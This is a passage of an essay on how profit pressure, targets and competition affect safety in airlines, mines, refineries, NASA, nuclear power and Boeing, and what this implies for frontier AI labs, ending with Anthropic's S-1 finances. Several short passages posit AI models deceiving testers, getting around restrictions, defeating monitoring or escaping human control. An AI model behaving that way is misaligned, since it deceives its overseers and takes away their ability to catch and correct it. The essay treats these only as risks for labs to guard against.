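*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accident rate the following year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17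 accidents per million departures.

The relationship became stronger when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years. Lasting differences in management quality therefore can't explain it, although a change of management could still have affected both profits and safety.

Profits seemed to matter most at smaller airlines and had no clear effect at the largest, but the accident data were too imprecise to establish that the groups differed. The results were clearer for reported incidents, meaning dangerous events that did no serious harm. At small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports, which may reflect willingness to report more than danger. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money or may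 face closer supervision from the federal safety regulator. Frontier AI labs can also raise money, but no regulator with comparable experience supervises them.

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, so they allow more precise tests. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined US injury records from 2002 to 2009 and found that firms with more debt had more injuries the following year. Dangerous industries may borrow more for other reasons, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, each time comparing affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

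| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break in 2004 for bringing foreign profits home | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Assumes firms could spend all these profits at home |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of firms with large debts falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | The groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
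| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces in 19 firms |

The actual changes in cash were only about 30% to 40% as large as those in the table, so the percentages are extrapolations. But the events affected largely different firms, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated flaws had pushed all three results in the same direction.

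The injuries also appear to have cost the firms' owners money. An injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower market value the next year, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury cost the firm about $99,000. Bad management could explain both the injuries and the lower value, although higher injury rates predicted lower value later and not the reverse. If the link is causal, some firms underweighted safety even for their own interests, not just society's. Safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so a firm short of cash may cut it even when it would be profitable in the long run. Research meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster pays off even more slowly, and its benefits are even harder to measure.

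Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more say in how it is run. But an older study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt overall had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, that it did not adjust for lasting differences between firms, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

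### When business is booming

When the price of a metal rises, a mine can afford more safety equipment, but it also loses more in sales for every hour it stops work to make repairs. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used swings in world commodity prices to find out which effect was larger in US metal mines. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules. Events that gave mines more cash without making extra production more valuable reduced injuries.

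The causal argument is that world prices move for reasons unrelated to safety at any particular mine. But a mine may hire inexperienced workers during a boom, so some of the extra injuries may be due to inexperience rather than a decision to neglect precautions.

A frontier lab resembles a mine in a boom more than an airline short of cash if it can easily raise billions of dollars but expects to lose customers with every month of delay. It could spend generously on safety research and still refuse to postpone a release. In that case, its safety budget would be a poor measure of how much weight it gives the danger.

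### Just meeting the target

Managers may also cut corners to meet profit forecasts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) combined US injury records from 2002 to 2011 with financial data on 868 firms. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they focused on firms that met analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Managers at these firms probably had the strongest reason to look for small last-minute savings.

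*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than other firms. Injuries were higher where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees had heavier workloads.

Firms that missed the forecast and firms that beat it comfortably both had fewer injuries than firms that barely met it, a pattern that a simple link between poor profits and poor safety would not produce. However, firms were not randomly assigned to these groups. An unexpected rush of orders might have both lifted profits to the forecast and exhausted workers, even if managers were not trying to satisfy analysts.

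Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its target. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously trades safety for meeting the target.

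Madsen's finding that airlines were also safer when they did much worse than usual conflicts with Rose's finding that lower profits go with more accidents. Rose tested for a steady rise or fall in accidents as profits change, so she could have missed a peak in the middle. The two studies also cover mostly different years and airlines. Madsen's result fits March and Shapira's conclusion that performance targets strongly affect managers' decisions about risk. It suggests that the most dangerous time for an AI lab may be shortly before a promised release date or a fundraising round, whether or not the company is in financial trouble.

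### When a company can avoid the bill

The Texas oil industry provides a test of whether firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage they cause. A small producer can go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up its wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require producers to post a bond that the state could draw on if they failed to do the cleanup. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the industry at once. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records.

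Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil output slightly, and environmental damage fell sharply. The largest fifth did not change their output, as one would expect of firms that could already pay for the harm they were likely to do. Some small producers may have left because they could not afford the bond, rather than because they were unusually dangerous. The bonds also covered damage that an insurer could estimate from experience, but an insurer can't estimate the damage from an exotic catastrophe that way.

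Being able to pay doesn't always make a company careful. DuPont released C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, into the environment around a plant in West Virginia, which eventually cost it around $1 billion. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), the legal scholar Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales concluded from documents in the resulting lawsuits that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, given a reasonable estimate of its chance of being caught, although it was very harmful to society.

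An example with assumed figures shows how such a large bill can fail to deter a company. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats $1 billion due in 30 years as a cost of about $57 million today. If it also sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will trace the harm to it, the expected cost is about $14 million. It will therefore reject a $20 million precaution, even if the harm to other people is many times greater.

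The DuPont case suggests that a solvent, well-informed company may neglect a danger when the harm is slow and hard to trace, though it is a single case, and researchers chose it because the harm came to light. Harm from a pathogen made with AI's help might be equally hard to trace.

### When competition and scrutiny do no harm

Airlines again provide some of the best evidence on the other side. In 1978, the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, which exposed established airlines to new competitors. Rose's data do not show the increase in accidents that would be expected if competition generally made airlines careless. Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* reports that she also projected the 1955–1977 accident trend over the next nine years and found that actual rates were close to the projection or slightly below it. Economist William Shughart and a co-author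 of the Cato article had earlier looked for harm in passenger deaths per mile flown between 1964 and 1986 and found none.

The Cato Institute favours deregulation, but Rose's work supports its account. The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Flying was already becoming safer, and better aircraft could have hidden some of the harm caused by competition. The government also kept the safety rules and deregulated only the business side of the industry. The result is therefore good evidence that an industry can be both competitive and safe under a strong regulator, but weaker evidence about an industry without one.

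Unlike customers of emissions testing stations, who gain from leniency, airline passengers bear much of the harm from a crash. Passengers, employees and insurers all have reason to punish a dangerous airline. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which competition improved quality that customers could see, with car dealers and supermarkets keeping more goods in stock when they had more competitors. But airline passengers can't easily judge safety. Savage, in a book chapter on airline economics, points out that safety is arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures that leave the mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety.

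Financial analysts may also do more good than the research on profit forecasts suggests. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates. The relationship is stronger where internal governance is weak or unions are rare, which is where outside monitoring should matter most. Managers of these firms are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may prefer to follow well-run firms, which would explain some of this pattern. The finding is compatible with the research on profit forecasts, because a forecast can tempt managers to cut corners in a particular year even if regular questions from analysts make the firm safer overall.

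### From common failures to unprecedented ones

Economists could do these studies because the failures were common enough to count. The airlines in Rose's study had roughly 980 accidents, about 120 of them fatal, and her estimates became much less precise when she used only the fatal ones. Bennett and colleagues measured a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point using 28 million tests. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes. The nearest equivalent would be to count smaller lapses, such as safety tests that a lab shortened or skipped, and see whether they became more common when a rival was about to release a model.

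The size of these effects can't be carried over to exotic risks. A firm that neglects worker safety soon has more injuries, higher costs and possibly a visit from an inspector, all of which push it to correct the problem. Exotic risks lack this feedback, so the same commercial pressure could lead a lab to neglect them even more. On the other hand, executives may give more attention to the possibility of killing millions of people than to routine injuries.

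Many frontier labs also differ from ordinary firms in their founders' stated aims. Several leaders say they entered the industry to make AI safe, and evidence from the structural genomics groups suggests that an organization's mission can protect the quality of its work. But those groups also had public money that did not depend on finishing first, and Hill and Stein's comparison can't separate the effects of funding and mission. Most frontier labs have to persuade customers and investors to keep paying, so they may lack whatever protection secure funding gave the biologists.

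## Accident investigations in other industries

Accident investigators can read a company's emails and internal studies and question the people who wrote them. This can reveal what managers knew about a danger and why they let it continue, which statistics on injuries or failed inspections rarely show. Investigators often find that somebody had given a warning. The official reports on four well-known disasters give four different reasons why a warning might not lead to action.

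### Texas City: the wrong measure of safety

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid spurted from a tall stack open to the air. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) puts the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion.

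A flare, which burns escaping gas, and a vessel large enough to catch escaping liquid would have made the unit much safer. In the 15 years before the explosion, managers rejected several staff proposals to remove the refinery's open stacks, mainly because of the cost. In 1993 Amoco, then the refinery's owner, rejected a $400 million project to replace them all. In 2002, contractors designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether it should also serve the unit that later exploded. Leaving that unit out would save $150,000 on the pipe. The refinery manager left it out and told staff to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases."

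A full connection to a flare would have cost more than the price difference between the pipe sizes. Later in 2002, BP began a refinery-wide project to cut pollution from the stacks, and its engineers considered connecting this unit to a flare. The estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, and managers then cut the project back to what the pollution rules required. Even at $89 million, the project would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of a $1.5 billion accident by about six percentage points over the life of the equipment. But according to the Safety Board, the project team did not consider safety standards, so it had no reason to make that calculation.

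Engineers distinguish between personal safety, which means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker, and process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions. A refinery can improve at one while getting worse at the other, because seat belts and handrails don't stop a corroded pipe from failing. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The Safety Board's figures for Texas City show a large gap between the two kinds of safety.

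| Measure | What happened to it | Did it affect bonuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | Managers reported a "best ever" rate in July 2004 | Yes, as the only safety measure |
| Leaks and other escapes of material | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |
| Process safety tasks completed | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | Not after 2003 |

The refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula. Safety counted for 10% of the bonus plan and cost measures for 50%.

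Many people knew that BP's Texas City refinery was dangerous. Executives in London received a 2002 study that raised serious concerns about a major accident after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts". The consultants explained that an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might come "on someone else's watch." A senior BP safety executive later said that the company's leaders had considered stepping in but did not because injury rates had improved.

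The two investigations differ about the role of money. The Safety Board found that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had impaired process safety, and it cites orders from BP's leaders to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and again for 2005. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. BP was not short of cash, since the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. Its managers also did not have to comply with the cuts, since the head of another BP refinery thought the 1999 cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full.

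A frontier lab could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by everyday failures, such as offensive replies, invented facts or models being tricked into breaking their rules. The closest equivalents of a refinery's leaks would be models getting around restrictions, monitoring systems failing and safety tests running overdue. A lab could count these too and tie bonuses to them.

Regulators can also rely on the wrong measure. The US workplace safety agency chose which plants to inspect largely by their injury rates, and it had not planned a full process safety inspection at Texas City.

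### Challenger: warning signs that became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found that gas had eroded some of these rings or blown past them, neither of which the designers had expected.

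The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the US president. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), describes how officials came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. On one flight, gas had eaten into a ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

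The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. In her account, NASA's managers followed the agency's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. Each decision to fly seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades tended to crack. NASA had started from a Federal Aviation Administration rule that allows a part to run for only half as long as two samples have run without failing, and that counts a crack as a failure. NASA later allowed the blades 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and that no engine had ever failed by that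 definition.

Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and he thought special care might bring the rate down to slightly below 1 in 100. The engineers disagreed among themselves about the main engines. Those at the NASA centre responsible for the engines estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000.

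Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. That record could not settle whether the risk per flight was about 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as managers did. Even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79%, so the record was little evidence against the engineers. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

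NASA had no shareholders, but it needed money from Congress. It had promised cheap, routine spaceflight and planned to increase flights from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report to such pressures. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding. In June 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he said that the agency had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. Redesigning the joint would have meant grounding the shuttles and abandoning the schedule. After the accident, NASA did not fly a shuttle again for more than two and a half years.

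There was also some commercial pressure. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, because cold makes rubber stiff. Their managers withdrew the advice after officials at NASA, the company's customer, objected.

Public ownership alone would therefore not protect an AI project from this kind of error. A government laboratory that had promised politicians a breakthrough by a certain date might also talk itself into ignoring warning signs. At any AI developer, the drift could begin when a model deceives its testers and the staff can't fully explain why. If the developer releases the model and nothing bad happens, the next deceptive model will seem less alarming. Managers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which test results would stop a release. But NASA had written criteria too, and its officials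 relaxed them, so the safeguard works better if someone outside the project has to approve any change.

### Fukushima: more study instead of a decision

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's coast caused a tsunami that reached more than 15 metres above sea level at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for 5.7 metres. The water disabled the backup power that the cooling systems needed, and three reactors melted down.

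In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of about 15.7 metres was possible. They assumed that an earthquake as large as one that struck further north in 1896 could happen off Fukushima, as a government research body had suggested in 2002. Company executives asked a committee of Japan's civil engineering society to study the method of calculation, and did not order new defences. According to Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* (2012), company officials dismissed the estimate as "unrealistic", and TEPCO did not tell the nuclear regulator that a tsunami of more than 10 metres was possible until four days before one arrived.

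TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* defends the decision on the ground that the 2008 figure was a trial calculation based on a hypothetical earthquake, and was not reliable enough to use in designing a plant. Asking experts to check a surprising result is normally good practice. It is also much cheaper than building a sea wall, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and taken about four years. A wall begun in 2008 would not have been finished before the 2011 tsunami, but watertight doors or backup generators on higher ground might have been.

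What a company does while it studies a risk matters. Suppose TEPCO had put the chance of such a tsunami at 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of one during a three-year study would then have been about 0.3%. The Japanese government later put the cost of the accident at about $190 billion, and 0.3% of that is $570 million. An expected loss of that size could justify substantial spending on doors and generators in the meantime, even if the study had a fair chance of proving the estimate wrong.

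Executives also had reasons to put off an answer. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which Japan's parliament set up, found that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they would have interfered with running its plants and weakened its position in lawsuits. Building a seawall would have meant admitting that reactors already in operation were unsafe.

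A lab that finds a worrying result can likewise order more tests while the model stays on sale. The tests are a way of managing the risk if the lab has set a date for the answer, decided what it will do if the result holds up, and restricted the model until then. Without such terms, managers can always find a respectable reason to delay, because research on AI will leave some uncertainty for a long time.

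### Boeing 737 MAX: a promise that made disclosure expensive

The case closest to the argument about AI labs is the Boeing 737 MAX, which involved a direct rival and a demanding customer. In late 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, which was quicker than developing a new plane. The larger engines affected how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

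In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to force the nose down repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the crashes partly to Boeing's promises to its customers. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the new version without expensive simulator training. Boeing agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. Southwest went on to order more than 200 of the planes, so Boeing stood to lose more than $200 million.

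This promise gave Boeing's staff a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. In 2013, employees noted that regulators might require more certification work and training if they emphasized it as a new function. They decided to present it outside the company as an extension of an existing system, and Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing already had evidence of the danger from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

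After the first crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed the fault, the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came before that software was ready. The grounding that followed cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). That was far more than the price cut, worth hundreds of millions, that Boeing had avoided by taking the risk.

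The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and rivalry with Airbus is only part of their explanation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among five main factors, along with faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment. Airbus faced the same rivalry and did not have these crashes, so competition alone can't explain them. But the simulator clause shows how competition for customers can affect safety even if nobody proposes taking more risk. Once Boeing had made the promise, any employee who drew attention to the new software risked costing the company money.

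An AI lab might also promise business customers that its next model will arrive by a certain month, or that it will do everything the present one does. If the lab's safety team then finds a dangerous ability, acting on that finding would break a contract. The FAA had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees. AI labs similarly run most of the tests on their own models, so outsiders depend on them to reveal bad results.

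### How nuclear operators came to police one another

Some industries have done better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year. The discussion of liability describes its inspections and their link to insurance. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes an appalling state of safety before the accident and a remarkable transformation after it.

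His title gives the main reason. Operators believed that after another serious accident, the public and the government might shut down every plant in the country, however well it was run. The United States had about 70 reactors at the time. If all were equally dangerous, a company that owned two of them would find that 97% of the accident risk came from other companies' plants. Even if its own two were perfectly safe, it could still lose its business, so it had good reason to care how other companies ran theirs.

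Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to care about safety at other plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the federal nuclear regulator, calls the Price-Anderson Act a "suicide pact" because it made operators share the cost of one another's accidents. He also credits the inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look for trouble.

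INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. At a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, its president revealed how each plant had scored, so the head of a badly run company heard the result in front of his peers. This did not always work, and INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The plant's owner replaced its leaders only after the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant in 1987. INPO's inspectors could identify problems, but they needed the backing of a government agency that could shut down a reactor.

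People disagree about how much credit INPO deserves. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who taught themselves enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and to stricter enforcement after the accident, which it says Congress began to weaken in the 1990s. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, claims that the regulator let serious problems go unrepaired for nearly twenty years. If so, stricter enforcement can't explain all of the improvement, but INPO didn't get those problems fixed either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record doesn't show whether INPO or the regulator is responsible.

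Frontier labs have some of the same reasons to watch one another, because a disaster at one could ruin them all. Inspections would also be easier to organize with only a handful of labs. The main obstacle is competition. In 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator lost no customers by showing another company how its plant worked. A lab that let a rival's engineers inspect it might give away the methods that keep it ahead. Competition law could also make it risky for labs to agree on when to release their products. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably need staff who don't work for any lab, which would make it harder to recruit people with recent experience.

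### Selection and hindsight

Investigators start with a disaster and look for its causes, so they see few of the organizations that behaved the same way without coming to harm. The Baker Panel noted that BP was not alone in judging process safety by injury rates. Suppose 80 of 100 refineries do this and the other 20 use better measures. If four of the 80 and one of the 20 explode, investigators would find the misleading measure in four of the five explosions and might well blame it. But the chance of an explosion would be 5% in both groups, so the measure would have made no difference.

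Knowing the outcome also makes a danger look more obvious than it was. The Safety Board's investigators went through more than 30,000 documents, and in a collection that large, some are bound to look prophetic. The Texas City refinery's business plan from a week before the explosion included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Twenty-three workers had died there in the previous 30 years, so another death within 18 months was likely even without an explosion. When the refinery's staff listed its top 80 major accident risks in 2003, they left out both the unit that exploded and its type of stack, although an environmental review had ranked these stacks second among its concerns.

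Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not have predicted the tsunami from the evidence they had.

Some evidence is less open to these objections. British regulators investigated three accidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland and concluded that the company was relying on injury rates and had no adequate measures of the danger of a major accident. BP acknowledged at the time that injury rates could give "a false sense of security". This diagnosis came before the explosion at Texas City, so it didn't rely on hindsight about that explosion. NASA also repeated its error. Pieces of insulating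 foam had struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth.

Case studies can therefore show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how common it is. The four disasters were chosen because warnings went unheeded, so they can't be used to estimate what fraction of warnings organizations ignore, or how often commercial pressure is the reason. The Baker Panel comes closest to providing a comparison, because it found complacency about serious process risks at all five of BP's American refineries, only one of which had suffered a disaster on this scale.

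### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

AI labs can also confuse everyday safety with process safety, since the mistake only requires that common failures be easier to count than rare ones. Gradually accepting warning signs may be even more dangerous for AI labs than it was for NASA. NASA's engineers knew there should be no erosion, because the designers had said so. Nobody designs a large AI model part by part, and no specification limits how often it may deceive a tester, so a lab has a less clear baseline for noticing when its standards begin to slip.

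These accidents differ from AI catastrophes most in how well people understood the danger. Engineers had long known that refineries explode, seals leak, tsunamis flood coasts and sensors fail, and in each case they knew of a precaution that would have helped. No one has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, and no one knows of a precaution comparable to installing a flare at a refinery. A warning inside a lab is likely to be vaguer than those at Texas City, which may give a manager better grounds for rejecting it but also makes a sound warning easier to dismiss.

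Leaders of frontier labs talk publicly about catastrophe, whereas BP's executives seem to have given little thought to the possibility of a refinery explosion. This openness should make it easier for an employee to raise the subject, but it may not help managers judge a particular fault. NASA's managers knew that rockets could explode, but they still misjudged the O-rings.

BP and Boeing lost far more from their accidents than the rejected precautions would probably have cost them, so shareholders with full information might have wanted those precautions. Their failures are mostly evidence of misjudgment and of information that did not reach or persuade the people in charge. They provide little evidence about companies that correctly expect others to bear the loss. In an exotic catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on others, so a lab could have the same internal failings as BP and less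 financial reason to correct them.

Rebuilding a refinery or raising a sea wall takes years, but a lab that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours. Because this decision is so easy to reverse, the lab gives up less by being cautious. The lab loses this advantage if it has published the model for anyone to download, or if the danger arises during training and the system is already beyond the lab's control.

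The other industries also had time to learn from their failures. According to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025), the Safety Board has closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after Texas City. NASA redesigned its joints and Boeing rewrote its software, but only after people had died. AI labs might not get a second chance after an exotic catastrophe, so they would have to act on warnings alone. The organizations in all four cases failed to do this.

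## What the labs' finances, ownership and budgets show

Accident investigators usually see a company's private papers only after a disaster. Until then, outsiders depend on what the company publishes for other reasons. One such document is the S-1 prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, as a company must before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The filing and related disclosures help outsiders work out what the company would lose by delaying a model, who could order a delay despite that loss, and how much of its computing power goes to safety. Outsiders can learn less from them about why its managers make the choices they do.

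### Sales, bills and customers

The table gives figures from the S-1, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing power and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
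| The part spent on serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed noteholders grew on paper as its value rose. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue rose another 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion.

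Anthropic has ordered roughly $500 billion of computing power years ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). That includes $110 billion from Amazon, $114.5 billion from Google and $120.5 billion from a subsidiary of SpaceX, which also owns the rival lab xAI. Anthropic cannot cancel several of these deals, so it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Indian Express cites a total of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

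Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, roughly a third less. One more quarter of similar growth would nearly close the gap. If sales stopped growing, revenue would not cover the computing power already on order, let alone salaries.

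Anthropic could also lose much of that revenue quickly. Its five biggest customers provided about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it in AI, and 47% of its 2025 sales went through their cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. A supplier that wanted faster releases would therefore have some leverage, although this is not evidence that any supplier has used it.

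OpenAI's position in 2025 looked weaker. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, which is also a major investor. A lab in that position can't go long without raising more money. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so a late model threatens their finances less directly.

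### What a late model costs

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft of the prospectus, in which the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." Its bills for computing power come due whether or not it has a new model to sell. Its computing deal with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

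Fixed costs like these magnify the effect of a revenue shortfall on profit. Suppose a company plans for $10 billion of revenue and $9 billion of costs, but delaying a model for safety work leaves revenue 20% short. If its costs fell in proportion, it would still make $0.8 billion. If $8 billion of the costs are fixed, it loses $0.8 billion instead. A safety delay is therefore much more expensive for a company that has already committed to paying for its computing power.

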